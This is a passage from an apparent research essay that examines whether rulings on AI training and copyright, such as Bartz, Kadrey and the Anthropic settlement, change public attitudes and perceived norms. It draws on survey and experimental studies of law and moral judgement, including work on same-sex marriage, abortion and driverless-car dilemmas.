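Brown, in *Why AI's legal wins create leverage for journalists*, describes both holdings well but calls them rulings on motions to dismiss. They were rulings on summary judgment, as the law firm Bricker Graydon's *Anthropic AI* (2025) says of *Bartz*. The error obscures why Meta won *Kadrey*. The plaintiffs lost for lack of evidence, which could not have happened on a motion to dismiss.

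The full headline of TechSpot's article on *ROSS*, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), states without qualification that such training "isn't fair use". People who read only the headline would miss that ROSS was competing directly with Westlaw, which TechSpot mentions just below it, and that the judge called this an ordinary copyright case, which the article quotes.

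Accounts of the Anthropic settlement also differ. The headline of an NPR story by Veltman (2026), *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, suggests that a court ordered the payment, although the picture caption correctly calls it a settlement. Two lawyers, Webb and Sigmon (2025), wrote in *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History* that Alsup had found training on pirated copies unfair, but his finding against Anthropic concerned the permanent library it had made from those copies. Improve the News' *Anthropic to Pay $1.5B in Landmark AI Copyright Settlement* prints two opposing interpretations, one calling the deal a crucial victory for creators and the other saying that it validates AI training.

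Short accounts can be accurate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Authors Settle Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Targeting AI Training* gives both halves of *Bartz* in one sentence. We also can't judge how common mistakes are from a handful of examples. But each of the errors above makes AI developers' results in court look worse, or their wins look shakier, than they were. That may be a coincidence. If it is typical, some people who say they have heard about a court ruling on AI training will have a defeat in mind, and a researcher who assumes they heard about a permissive ruling will misinterpret their answers.

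### Guessing the law from one's own morals

People who hear nothing about a ruling still have beliefs about the law. Research on crime and employment provides good support for Nadler's observation that people tend to assume the law is what they think it should be.

*The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law* (Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith, 2001) tested whether people know their own state's criminal law. In the study, 203 university employees in Texas, Wisconsin, North Dakota and South Dakota read four short stories about possible crimes. They first chose the punishment they personally thought right, from none up to the death penalty, and then the punishment they thought their state would impose. If people know their own state's law, residents of a state with an unusual law should answer differently from everyone else.

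| Act in the story | State with the unusual law | Its law | Residents there who expected punishment | Residents of the other states who expected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past an unconscious mugging victim | Wisconsin | A crime | 36% | 39% |
| Not reporting a friend who has committed a serious crime | South Dakota | A crime | 80% | 76% |
| Killing an attacker when one could safely drive away | North Dakota and Wisconsin | A crime | 79% | 71% |
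| Killing a retreating burglar to recover stolen property | Texas | Not a crime | 49% | 77% |

In the first three stories, people's guesses about their state's law did not depend significantly on what the law actually was, but their own view of the right punishment did predict their guesses. People who had lived in the state longer were no more accurate. More education helped slightly, and only in Texas. On the duty to retreat, better-educated residents of North Dakota and Wisconsin were less accurate than other residents.

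Texans did seem to know, or guess, that their law was more lenient. But they were also more lenient themselves, so they could have guessed correctly from their own opinions. When Darley and colleagues controlled for differences in attitude, the difference in guesses disappeared. The researchers think it more likely that Texan attitudes shaped the law than the reverse.

The sample was small, and only 29% of those contacted took part. The study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of state law but could have missed a small one. But university employees are better educated than most people, so the general public might do no better.

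Pauline Kim found the same kind of mistake about employment law in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information* (1997). Most non-union private-sector workers in the United States are employed "at will", which means that their employer can fire them for almost any reason, or none. The main exceptions are reasons that a statute forbids, such as race. Kim surveyed more than 330 unemployed workers in the St. Louis area. Of these, 89% wrongly believed that it was illegal to fire someone out of personal dislike, and fewer than 10% answered more than half of six key questions correctly.

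Kim then surveyed workers in New York and California, where the exceptions to the rule are different. Kim (1999) reports in *Norms, Learning and Law* that workers in all three states gave very similar answers. Even those who had been dismissed themselves, or had been responsible for hiring and firing, were not significantly more accurate. Kim argues that because employers usually give a reason for firing people, workers come to regard this as a rule of fairness and then mistake that rule for a legal right.

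If people think about AI in the same way, many who consider it unfair to train on an artist's work without asking will assume that it is illegal. Disapproval is common. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent. People may also confuse fairness with copyright. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) cites a study of 432 laypeople, who were most likely to credit the authorship and copyright of AI art to the user and to the artists whose work was in the training data, although the fair use rulings give those artists no such share.

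The analogy with employment is imperfect, however, because the law on AI training is unsettled. Kim could mark most answers right or wrong because at-will employment is an old and fairly clear rule. A person who guesses that AI training is illegal may turn out to be right about some kinds of training.

### What Americans believed in 2024

On 2 and 3 May 2024, more than a year before *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, YouGov (2024) asked about 12,800 US adults who was more likely to win the legal battles between AI companies and copyright owners. It told them to answer regardless of their own opinion. YouGov reports that 40% expected the copyright owners to win, 18% expected the companies to win, 14% thought both equally likely, and 28% were not sure.

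In the same poll, 44% said companies should not be allowed to train on the open internet, and 20% said they should. Opinions about what should happen were split similarly to predictions about what courts would do. This is consistent with people guessing the law from their own morals, but the published totals do not show whether the same people gave both answers. Some may instead have read about the lawsuits and thought the owners had a strong case.

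YouGov also asked how often AI companies have permission from copyright holders to use their content. Some 28% said rarely or never, and 22% said always or usually. YouGov's article describes these as beliefs about whether companies *ask* for permission, but a company can have permission under an open licence without asking. Among adults under 30, 13% thought that companies always have permission, compared with 4% of those over 65.

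Even people whose work may have been used to train AI often do not know whether it was. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that 22% of artists surveyed for a British government assessment said developers had used their work for training, while 63% were unsure. British law does not require developers to publish what they used for training.

The YouGov poll recorded what people expected before the main rulings, so it cannot show how the rulings affected their views. Someone who expected the copyright owners to win could have missed *Bartz*, heard about Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment a few months later, and concluded that she had been right.

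### How a small audience limits the effect

A simple formula shows how much depends on the number of people who hear:

change in the whole population = share who hear × average change among those who hear

Suppose that 20% of adults hear of a ruling, and that approval of AI training among them rises by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40%. If nobody else changes their mind, approval among all adults rises by 2 points (20% of 10). That is less than the Annenberg survey's margin of error of about 3.5 points, so an ordinary poll could easily fail to detect it. The 20% and 10-point figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured either for an AI ruling.

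Inaccurate news shrinks the effect further. Suppose 12% of adults hear correctly that the developer won and become 10 points more approving, while 8% hear incorrectly that it lost and become 10 points less approving. Average approval among all adults rises by 0.4 points (1.2 minus 0.8). A ruling can also move two groups' opinions in opposite directions and leave the average almost unchanged.

The formula also shows why an experiment can find a large effect when a national poll finds none. Experimenters tell everyone in one group about a ruling, including many people who would never otherwise have heard of it, as Hoekstra notes in describing criticisms of this method. Their result estimates the ruling's effect on people who hear about it, but not the share of the public who hear. Multiplying the two could still overstate the effect on the public, because people who follow AI news probably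 have firmer opinions than the average participant.

A ruling can also influence people who never hear of it. PYMNTS reported that the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings seemed to embolden technology firms. A company's lawyers might read *Bartz* and decide that staff can safely use a chatbot, and thousands of employees would then get used to it without knowing of the case. Journalists who follow the courts might stop describing training as theft, and their readers might pick up the milder language. If these changes made the 80% who heard nothing 1 point more approving, that would add 0.8 points to the original 2. Nobody has measured this indirect effect for AI either, and approval could fall instead if employees resented having to use the chatbot.

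## Rulings as evidence of what other people approve

A ruling can change what people think others believe without changing their own views. A designer who dislikes image generators might hear that a developer has won in court and conclude that fewer people share her dislike than she had thought. She may still dislike them, but perceived norms affect whether people feel able to state their opinions in public, as Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023) note in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*. If many people like her keep quiet, politicians will hear less opposition to AI than exists.

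Researchers have measured changes in perceived norms about speeding, same-sex marriage, abortion and other subjects, but apparently not in response to rulings on AI. The evidence in this section therefore applies to AI only by analogy.

### Inferring public opinion from a decision

People usually have to guess what the rest of the country thinks. Richard McAdams argues that they can infer something about voters' views from the laws legislators pass, because legislators who want to be re-elected have a reason to find out what voters approve of. In the University of Chicago Law School summary of his lecture, McAdams gives the example of a new smoking ban, which might reveal that disapproval of smoking is rising or that lawmakers now believe smoke is harmful. Either discovery could make non-smokers more willing to confront smokers, and smokers more willing to give way, even if the police never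 enforce the ban.

This inference works only if the person is unsure what others think and believes that public opinion influences the people making the decision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the second condition matters.

Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that 40% or 60% of Americans approve of training AI on copyrighted books, so her best estimate is 50%. She then hears that a court has ruled for a developer. How far she should revise her estimate depends on how much more likely she thinks that ruling would be if 60% approved than if 40% did.

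| Who she thinks made the decision | Chance of this decision if 60% approve | Chance if 40% approve | Her new estimate of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators who follow voters closely | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| A court loosely in touch with public opinion | 70% | 50% | about 52% |
| A judge who ignores public opinion | 60% | 60% | 50% |

In the first row, the decision is four times as likely if 60% approve, so she now thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is 60%. Her new estimate is 80% of 60 plus 20% of 40, or 56%. In the last row, the decision is equally likely either way, so she learns nothing about the public. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for other numbers. Someone who had just read a reliable poll would barely change her estimate in any of the three cases, because she would already know how many people approve.

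The calculation uses her beliefs about how judges decide, which may be wrong. If she assumes that a judge considers public opinion, his ruling can change her estimate of it even if he never thinks about it.

### When a tough law sends the wrong message

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025) modeled this idea mathematically in *Laws and Norms*. Each person chooses whether to do something that benefits others, such as not polluting. Her choice depends on how much she cares about other people, what the action costs her after any reward or penalty, and what others will conclude about her character. A lawmaker sets the reward or penalty and knows something the public does not, such as how public-spirited most people are or how much damage the pollution does. People therefore look to the law for clues about what the lawmaker knows.

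A lawmaker who knows more than the public about people's willingness to help should choose a lighter penalty than she otherwise would. A heavy penalty would suggest that most people misbehave unless forced not to, which would weaken the social pressure to behave well. If she instead knows more about the damage that misbehavior causes, she should choose a heavier penalty to convince people that the damage is serious. So people could take a strict AI law as evidence that the technology is dangerous or that developers can't be trusted, and a mild one as reassurance on either point.

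In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lawmaker has no reason to adjust penalties for the sake of the message if they cost society nothing to impose, because she can set them high enough to get the behaviour she wants. The law in their model also cannot signal how closely people watch and judge each other.

The model suits a legislature better than a court. A judge who decides whether training is fair use applies an existing statute, and usually has no better information about public opinion than a newspaper reader.

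An experiment by Tyran and Feld, cited by Bénabou and Tirole, suggests that a rule's effect depends on who makes it. People played a game in which each could contribute to a common fund or just benefit from what others put in. A penalty too small to deter selfish players had no effect when the experimenters imposed it. When the players voted for the same kind of penalty, contributions rose significantly, largely because votes in favour led players to expect each other to contribute more. A federal judge's ruling resembles the imposed penalty, since nobody voted for it.

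Galbiati and colleagues found that after the British government introduced its Covid-19 lockdown, a substantially larger share of people believed that most others approved of such measures. This fits McAdams's theory, but people were also hearing constantly about the virus and could have changed their beliefs for that reason.

### Judging people just over the legal limit

This problem affects most research on new laws, because laws and norms influence each other and both respond to outside events. Many earlier researchers also measured only behaviour and had to guess at the norms behind it. Funk, for example, found that turnout fell after four Swiss cantons abolished the legal duty to vote. The fine had usually been less than a dollar, so it can hardly explain the fall, but Funk had not measured what voters thought others approved of.

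In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) avoided both difficulties by studying laws that set a numerical limit. If the blood alcohol limit for drivers is 0.08%, a driver at 0.081% is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.079%. Without the law, people would have little reason to judge the two drivers differently, so a sudden drop in approval exactly at the limit is probably an effect of the law.

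In the working-paper version, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) describe five short stories:

- a man has sex with a younger person he met at a party, after checking her identity card;
- a shopkeeper sells alcohol to a youth known as a local vandal;
- a traveller brings cash into the country without declaring it;
- a woman drives home after drinking on a night out;
- a woman drives fast on a motorway.

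The researchers varied the age, amount or speed so that some participants read about an act just inside the law and others about one just outside it. In every story, the person knew the limit and could check which side of it they were on.

Participants were asked how socially appropriate the behaviour was. The researchers paid them for matching other people's answers so that they would report the perceived norm rather than their own opinion. Some played a coordination game, in which a participant earned money if her rating agreed with other participants' ratings. Others earned money by correctly guessing opinions that people had already stated. A participant who saw nothing wrong with undeclared cash but expected most people to disapprove therefore had a financial reason to rate it as inappropriate.

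The main experiment used 1,248 people in the UK, including two samples chosen to represent the general population. Perceived approval dropped sharply at the legal limit in the stories about sex, alcohol sales and cash, but the effect was weaker or absent for drink-driving and speeding. Lane and colleagues offer some evidence that the effect depends on whether people think offenders act deliberately and whether the authorities can detect them. A driver can easily go slightly over a speed limit by accident, unlike a shopkeeper who checks a customer's age and then sells them alcohol illegally.

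In follow-up experiments with a further 4,569 people, arbitrary thresholds with no legal meaning did not produce similar drops. This makes it less likely that participants in the coordination game were using the legal limit merely as a convenient point to coordinate on, although a real limit is better known than an invented one. Results were also similar in China, where the rule of law is weaker. By publication, the project had about 7,000 participants in the UK, the United States and China.

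These results are good evidence that law can change perceived norms, but they don't show that people treat law as a clue to public opinion. In the model that Lane and colleagues use, the law contains no information about what others think. It changes how people judge those who break it. Someone who exceeds the legal limit despite the risk of a penalty and a criminal record probably cares less about others than someone who stops just short, so observers think worse of the person who exceeds it. In one follow-up experiment, participants did judge people on the illegal side differently for trustworthiness, honesty and altruism.

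The two explanations have different implications for AI. If people infer public opinion from rulings, a win for a developer should make training seem more popular. If they infer character from lawbreaking, the win removes one reason to think badly of the developer, but it isn't evidence of how many people approve of what the developer does. Anthropic's downloading of pirated books could make people think worse of its character, because many already knew that piracy was illegal. Training on purchased books is different, because no court had clearly ruled on whether it was legal when the company did it.

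The method also measures only the gap between legal and illegal acts under established limits, mostly set by statute, so we can't use it to estimate the effect of a single new ruling. It also misses changes further from the limit. Lane and colleagues suggest that people may accept 74 miles an hour when the limit is 70, but might disapprove of it if the limit fell to 65.

### When the law matters more, and for whom

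Two later studies used the same approach to test when the effect is strongest. *Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,913 people, who also earned money for their answers. The law changed perceived norms most when a story left it unclear whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its effect shrank when the researchers added morally relevant information.

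By analogy, a ruling should influence perceived norms about training AI on books, an unfamiliar practice, more than norms about a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself. Most people already know what others think of such a chatbot. But unlike the legal limits in the experiments, the law on AI training is unsettled, so people who are unsure about right and wrong may look to the law and find that judges disagree.

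*Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the law's effect on perceived norms depends on the race or gender of the person in the story, or of the person affected by the behaviour. In theory, it could. If courts wrongly convict members of one group more often, for example, a conviction reveals less about a member of that group. In experiments with about 4,000 residents of Florida and Texas, the law affected perceived norms in much the same way regardless of race or gender. Only one of the twelve stories showed a significant difference, in which gun laws created more stigma for black people who owned guns illegally than for white people who did.

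That exception may be a coincidence. With twelve independent, uncorrected tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 46%. Goerges and colleagues also considered whether real differences might cancel out, or whether people feel bound to judge everyone by the same standard.

The experiment varied who was being judged, so it did not test Nadler's theory that law affects the values of the groups people belong to, and that those groups then influence their members. We also do not know whether people would judge a small start-up and a large technology company the same way for the same illegal copying.

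### Same-sex marriage

The best-known study of a real court decision is about *Obergefell v. Hodges*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in June 2015 that same-sex couples have a right to marry. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) combined an experiment before the ruling with repeated surveys before and after it.

ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* reports that more than 1,600 people took part in the experiment. They read an article saying either that the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage or that it probably would not. According to Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), people who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support and became more supportive themselves, both of same-sex marriage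 and of gay people.

Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. A separate dataset comparing different people before and after the ruling showed the same pattern, which suggests that repeated questioning did not cause the result. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article by members of the research team, adds that liberals and conservatives both raised their estimates of other Americans' support.

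Attitudes changed only in the experiment, possibly because Tankard and Paluck compared people who expected a win with people who expected a loss, whereas many people in the surveys had probably expected the actual result for months. Another possible reason is that people in the experiment had just read the article. The surveys are the better guide to how a real ruling affects public opinion, and they suggest that a ruling can change perceived norms within weeks without changing personal attitudes.

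The size of the change is less certain. According to the Behavioral Scientist article, perceived support rose twice as much as personal support had risen over the previous 15 years. Personal support had grown by roughly 20 percentage points in that time, so perceived support would have jumped by about 40 points, which is hard to believe. The comparison may have been with the average yearly rise in personal support.

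The surveys also can't show that people inferred public approval from the ruling itself. The White House was lit up in rainbow colours, crowds celebrated, and newly married couples posted wedding photographs on social media. Anyone who saw this had direct evidence that many Americans approved and did not need to infer it from the ruling.

### Abortion

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* made it possible to separate the two explanations. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, although most Americans supported legal access. If people treat rulings as evidence of public opinion, *Dobbs* should have made them think that fewer Americans supported legal abortion. If they pay more attention to the public reaction, it could have made them think that more did.

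Clark and colleagues surveyed Americans in April 2022, in May after *Politico* published a leaked draft of the decision, and again starting three days after the final ruling. They repeatedly questioned one group, which began with 2,133 people, and also recruited new samples of about 5,000 people in May and June.

| What changed | Same people over time | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived public support for legal abortion, after the ruling | Up 2.4 points | Up 2.0 points |
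| Personal support for legal abortion, after the ruling | No significant change | Up 2.6 points |
| Belief that the Court should overturn *Roe v. Wade*, after the leak | Up 3.0 points | Up 6.4 points |

Perceived norms therefore moved in the opposite direction from the ruling. The changes were small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.7 to 4.1 points in the repeated surveys and 0.7 to 3.3 in the new samples. But Americans' own support for legal abortion had grown by only about 6 points in the previous decade. People's estimates of how many others had moral objections to abortion did not change significantly.

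As after *Obergefell*, people in the repeated surveys changed their view of what others approve of, but not their own view. This time, though, perceived norms moved against the ruling. In the new samples, personal support rose slightly, also against the ruling.

Some people did follow the Court on the legal question. After the leak, more people said that the justices should overturn *Roe*, the 1973 decision that established the right to abortion. Republicans accounted for most of the change. The average estimate of when a fetus becomes viable also fell, from just above 15 weeks of pregnancy to just below. The limit in the Mississippi law that the Court upheld was 15 weeks. So a person could accept the Court's guidance on the law without concluding that the country agreed with it.

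Clark and colleagues think that news of the public reaction explains the change in perceived norms. This is plausible, but their data do not prove it. Immediately after the ruling, about 4 million tweets engaged with polls showing majority support for legal abortion. The researchers identified 21 polls from the period, and 20 of them found strong support for abortion rights. People who had learned of the leak from social media estimated public support about 3 points higher than other people did. But they were also 11 points more supportive themselves, so they may have differed before they saw any posts.

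The researchers did not ask about perceived or personal support for legal abortion until after the leak, so the first two rows of the table leave out any change the leak had already caused. The Behavioral Scientist article reports that perceived support also rose after the leak among about 3,000 people the team had been following, by half as much as after *Obergefell*.

The earlier Bayesian example is consistent with this result. Suppose the woman hears of a ruling in favor of an AI developer from a court that she considers loosely in touch with the public. Her estimate of approval rises from 50% to about 52%. She then sees angry protests, which she thinks are twice as likely if 40% approve as if 60% do. Her estimate falls to about 48%, lower than before the ruling, because she treats the protests as stronger evidence against approval than the ruling was for it.

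Even heavy coverage may not make people's estimates of public opinion accurate. In *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens*, Fornaro (2025) examined how well Americans judged each other's views on abortion after *Dobbs*, and found that they tended to see the public as more conservative than it was. The many published polls gave people a good chance to learn what others thought. But strong moral beliefs and political conflict over abortion can produce "pluralistic ignorance", in which people misjudge what most others privately think.

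### What people could learn from one judge

A well-informed person should learn almost nothing about public opinion from a trial judge's ruling on AI training. Public approval is not one of the four fair use factors, and federal judges are not elected. If the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Kadrey* had offered better evidence, Meta might have lost without any change in public opinion.

Most people don't know much about how judges reach decisions. Darley and colleagues found that people tend to assume that the criminal law matches their own sense of justice. Someone who also assumes that it matches everyone else's could hear that AI training is legal and conclude that most people think it is acceptable. That conclusion would rest on a misunderstanding of how judges decide, but it would still change the person's perceived norm.

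The court's status may matter too. Tankard and Paluck suggested that people might have trusted the Supreme Court to know which way public opinion was moving. Fewer people would probably credit a district judge in San Francisco with that knowledge. But someone who hears only that "a court" has approved AI training may not know that it was a lower court.

A jury's verdict could be better evidence of what ordinary people think than a judge's ruling. The jurors who found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash were members of the public, although there were only a few of them and they had to apply the law to the evidence. A settlement is weaker evidence because its size depends on what the company might lose in court. People could still infer widespread disapproval from a settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion.

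If the *Dobbs* result applies to AI, the reaction to a ruling could matter more than the ruling. If journalists covering a developer's victory mentioned YouGov's 2024 poll, readers would learn that more people oppose training on the open internet than support it. A permissive ruling could then lower perceived approval. But *Dobbs* set off protests across the country and dominated the news, while far fewer people probably saw any public reaction to *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. Most rulings by a single judge will probably change perceived approval very little.

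National estimates could also hide changes within particular groups. Clark and colleagues asked what "people in America" believed, but a programmer deciding whether to admit using a coding assistant probably cares more about what other programmers think. If her colleagues celebrate an AI developer's victory in court, she may feel freer to talk about using the assistant. An illustrator whose colleagues are furious about the ruling may become more certain that they would respect her less for using an image generator.

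Judge Stein's decision on fair use in the OpenAI litigation would be a good opportunity to test these possibilities. Before the ruling, researchers would have to ask people what share of Americans they think approve of AI training and whether they approve of it themselves. They could then repeat both questions within days of the decision, and ask what people had heard about the ruling and the reaction to it. An experiment in which some people read only about the ruling, and others also read about protests or polls, would show whether the ruling or the reaction had changed their estimates of public approval.

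## Whether the law changes moral judgement

Surveys that followed the same people through *Obergefell* and *Dobbs* found changes in perceived norms but not in personal attitudes. The law appears to have more influence in experiments, where people who read that an act is illegal tend to judge it more harshly than people who read that it is legal. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) points out that real rulings come with political debate, media coverage and strong existing beliefs, which make the influence of legality itself hard to isolate. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing the law, but they then learn less about how people respond to a real court.

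In one of these experiments, Huang asked people to judge an AI system's decision under different laws. Nobody appears to have tested whether a ruling on AI training changes people's views of it, so even Huang's results apply to such rulings only by analogy.

### Routes from law to moral belief

Huang lists several ways the law might influence a person's morals. Some people may treat the law as a moral guide. Others may think it wrong to break even a law they consider mistaken, simply because they feel a duty to obey the law. The law may also set what counts as normal. If the law required cars to protect their passengers first, for example, sacrificing a passenger might seem like a deviation that needs an excuse. Some people may also treat the law as a sign of what others approve of.

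If a court rules that AI training is fair use, someone who defers to judges could be reassured about the practice. A duty to obey the law would give her no reason to approve of it, because the ruling doesn't require anyone to train a model. Her sense of what is normal would probably change slowly, as she got used to products that the courts had allowed to stay on sale.

Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that people feel a duty to obey the law. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) used a dictator game in *Norms as obligations*, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. According to UniDistance Suisse's *Normen als Verpflichtungen*, compliance with a legal norm was high whether it demanded generosity or selfishness, and people searched less for information that would have served their interests. But a player can follow a selfish rule without coming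 to believe that selfishness is right.

Two sets of experiments suggest that distrust of lawmakers does not weaken the law's effect on moral judgement, though it should if people defer to the law because they trust lawmakers. In *Law and moral order* (2018), legal outcomes influenced moral judgements whether or not people considered the legal system legitimate. Kara-Yakoubian and two colleagues found that people judged illegal acts more harshly even when the law came from a totalitarian government.

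Across four experiments, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues gave 1,053 people in Canada, most of them students, ten stories set in fictitious countries, about acts such as burning a national flag or abandoning a shopping trolley. Participants rated the same act as more wrong, and the person as less moral, when the story called the act "illegal" than when it called it "not illegal". The difference remained when the person had broken the law by accident, although participants rated deliberate lawbreaking most harshly. So disapproval of people who knowingly defy the law can explain only part of the effect.

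An earlier version of the paper, *Between Law and Conscience*, proposes that people use legal status as a mental shortcut when they judge an act. This explanation fits the results better than considered trust in lawmakers does. It also suggests that legal status may matter less to someone who already has a strong opinion about AI, but the experiments did not test that.

### A car that sacrifices its passenger

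In Huang's story, an AI system called Charlie drives a car along a country road with the owner in the back seat. A tree falls, and Charlie swerves to avoid it, but now the car is heading for two cyclists and cannot stop in time. Charlie can continue and seriously injure both cyclists, or swerve again into a deep ditch and seriously injure the owner.

Each participant read one of three statements about the law: a driverless car had to put its own passengers first, it had to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers, or the law did not cover such a situation. Charlie then crashed the car into the ditch, and participants chose whether this decision was morally prohibited, permissible or required. Huang excluded anyone who had attended law school, taken a course on AI or failed a comprehension question, which left 952 US adults.

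| What participants read about the law | Prohibited | Permissible | Required | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car must protect its passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% | 311 |
| The car must minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 331 |
| The law says nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 310 |

The two opposing laws produced clearly different answers. People answered "required" about 14 percentage points more often under the law that had the car minimise casualties than under the law that had it favour passengers, and they answered "prohibited" about 7 points less often. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference (p < 0.001 and p = 0.005).

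Even so, about 84% of the people who read the first version of the story, in which Charlie broke the law, thought the decision permissible or required. Similarly, a finding that an AI company acted illegally might not change most of its supporters' minds.

Huang also asked participants who bore some moral responsibility for the decision, and they could name more than one party. Of the roughly 106 who thought the decision was prohibited, 66% named the company that created Charlie, 43% named lawmakers, 32% named the car's owner and 11% named Charlie. People who object to what an AI system does may therefore blame the government as well as the developer.

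The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to real rulings:

- Participants read about an invented law in an imagined future and gave a single answer straight away. Huang did not test whether the effect lasted.
- The comprehension question was about the law. It may have led some participants to think that Huang wanted them to follow the law in their answers, or to set it aside. Researchers call this a demand effect.
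- Each law was a general rule for cars. Nobody read about a court, a lawsuit or a company that had won one.

The effect in real life could be smaller, because people often pay little attention to the law. Huang notes that it could also be larger once people have lived with driverless cars and the laws governing them for years.

### The pull of neutrality

"Permissible" was most common among people who read that the law did not address the crash. Huang suggests that the lack of a rule might influence people too. If driverless cars were everywhere and lawmakers had still set no rule for such a crash, a reader might conclude that society accepted either choice and move away from both "required" and "prohibited". Huang calls this possible tendency a pull of neutrality and thinks that an express permission might have the same effect.

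The results are consistent with such a pull but don't establish it. Suppose a fourth group had read the story without any mention of the law, and 40% of them had answered "required", 48% "permissible" and 12% "prohibited". Compared with this group, the silent law would have moved 5 points from "required" and 4 from "prohibited" to "permissible", while the law favouring passengers would have lowered "required" by 9 points and raised "prohibited" by 4. But compared with the silent law, the law favouring passengers would appear to have lowered "required" by only 4 points and raised "prohibited" by 8, which is roughly what Huang found.

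If the fourth group had instead answered exactly like the people who read that the law was silent, there would be no pull of neutrality, and Huang's three sets of results would be unchanged. Huang left such a group out because people who read nothing about the law would have made their own, unknown assumptions about it.

The effect of legal silence matters for AI because US courts had not ruled on generative AI training before 2025. If silence already makes people more willing to call a practice permissible, a later ruling that permits it may have little effect, and a ruling against it could have more. This assumes people knew the law was unsettled, but the 2024 YouGov poll suggests that many had already guessed who would win.

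### What an express permission does

Huang tested something closer to a permissive ruling in an earlier experiment, published in 2016. The experiment used the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway train from five people onto a track where it will hit one. According to Columbia Law School's *Students Assist Professor Bert Huang in Empirical Study of Law and Moral*, about 1,400 US adults took part. When they read that diverting the train was legally justified and that the bystander would not be liable, 4% called it morally prohibited, compared with 16% when they read that it was a crime and that the bystander would be liable.

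The contrast was greater when the person at the switch was a railway engineer. Only 2% thought diverting the train was prohibited if the engineer had a legal duty to minimise casualties and would be liable for failing to do so, compared with 26% if the engineer would be prosecuted for diverting it. The law still had some influence when participants were told that nobody would enforce it. In that case, 35% said the engineer was morally required to divert the train if there was a legal duty to minimise casualties, compared with 17% if diverting it was a crime.

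Penalties still seem to matter. Huang reports that the 2016 results suggested moral judgements differed more between opposing laws when participants expected liability. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2021) describe punishment as an important building block of moral reasoning, which may help explain this. People who see Anthropic's settlement as a punishment might therefore give it more moral weight than the company's win on fair use.

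Only 4% of people condemned an act that the law expressly justified, but this doesn't show that the permission changed anyone's mind, because perhaps only 4% would have condemned the act anyway. The comparison is with a crime, so the whole gap could come from the prohibition. Kara-Yakoubian's experiments leave the same doubt, since they compared "illegal" with "not illegal". *Law and moral order* did compare legal outcomes with people's default moral judgements, and found that the effect depended on the issue.

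The word "justified" also conveys more approval than "permitted", so a person might take it to mean "right in the circumstances" and not merely "lawful". An experimenter could test whether "fair use" also suggests moral approval by describing the same AI ruling as "fair use" to some people and as "not copyright infringement" to others.

Courts may influence moral judgements as much as legislatures do. *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches on moral judgment* (2022) reports experiments in which people rated ethically dubious acts that one of the two branches had permitted or prohibited. Participants judged the acts more moral when the law permitted them, and the effect was similar for both branches. Both influenced judgements by changing what people thought others approved of. This is a reason to consider evidence on statutes when assessing the effects of rulings.

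But *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches on moral judgment* also found that disagreement between the branches weakened their influence. The experiments did not cover disagreement between courts, which is the kind that exists over AI training. If disagreement between courts has the same effect, news that the Third Circuit had ruled against ROSS would weaken any reassurance people had taken from *Bartz*.

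### Copyright, credit and file sharing

People often ignore copyright law when they judge copying. *The Property in Intellectual Property* (Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier, 2026) cites a survey in which 78% of Americans considered infringement of physical property a serious offence, but only 40% said the same of intellectual property. It also cites Svensson and Larsson (2009), who found that young people felt almost no social pressure to avoid illegal file sharing. Even those who did not share files had mostly personal or technical reasons, not moral ones. In 2014, 51% of European adults had downloaded or streamed material illegally.

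File sharing is the closest precedent for AI training, because both involve mass copying of creative work without permission. It suggests that people may not see copying as wrong even when the law clearly prohibits it. But file sharers got free music for themselves, while an AI company gets a product to sell, so someone who excuses having downloaded songs as a student might still condemn a company for copying novels.

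Darcy and colleagues argue that people care more about who gets the credit. Copying a song leaves the original intact, but a plagiarist who claims to have written it takes the songwriter's credit and misleads the audience. In their first study, 657 Americans judged which of two acts of plagiarism was worse. For example, 72% said it was worse when the plagiarist had impressed six friends than when the plagiarist had impressed only one.

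In the second study, 1,355 Americans each read one story and rated what the main character did. The researchers then counted how many found it unacceptable:

| What the character did | Legal status, according to the researchers | Found it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Published a colleague's plot as his own | Legal | 94% |
| Published a colleague's finished story as his own | Illegal | 95% |
| Took credit for a ghostwriter's book | Legal | 85% |
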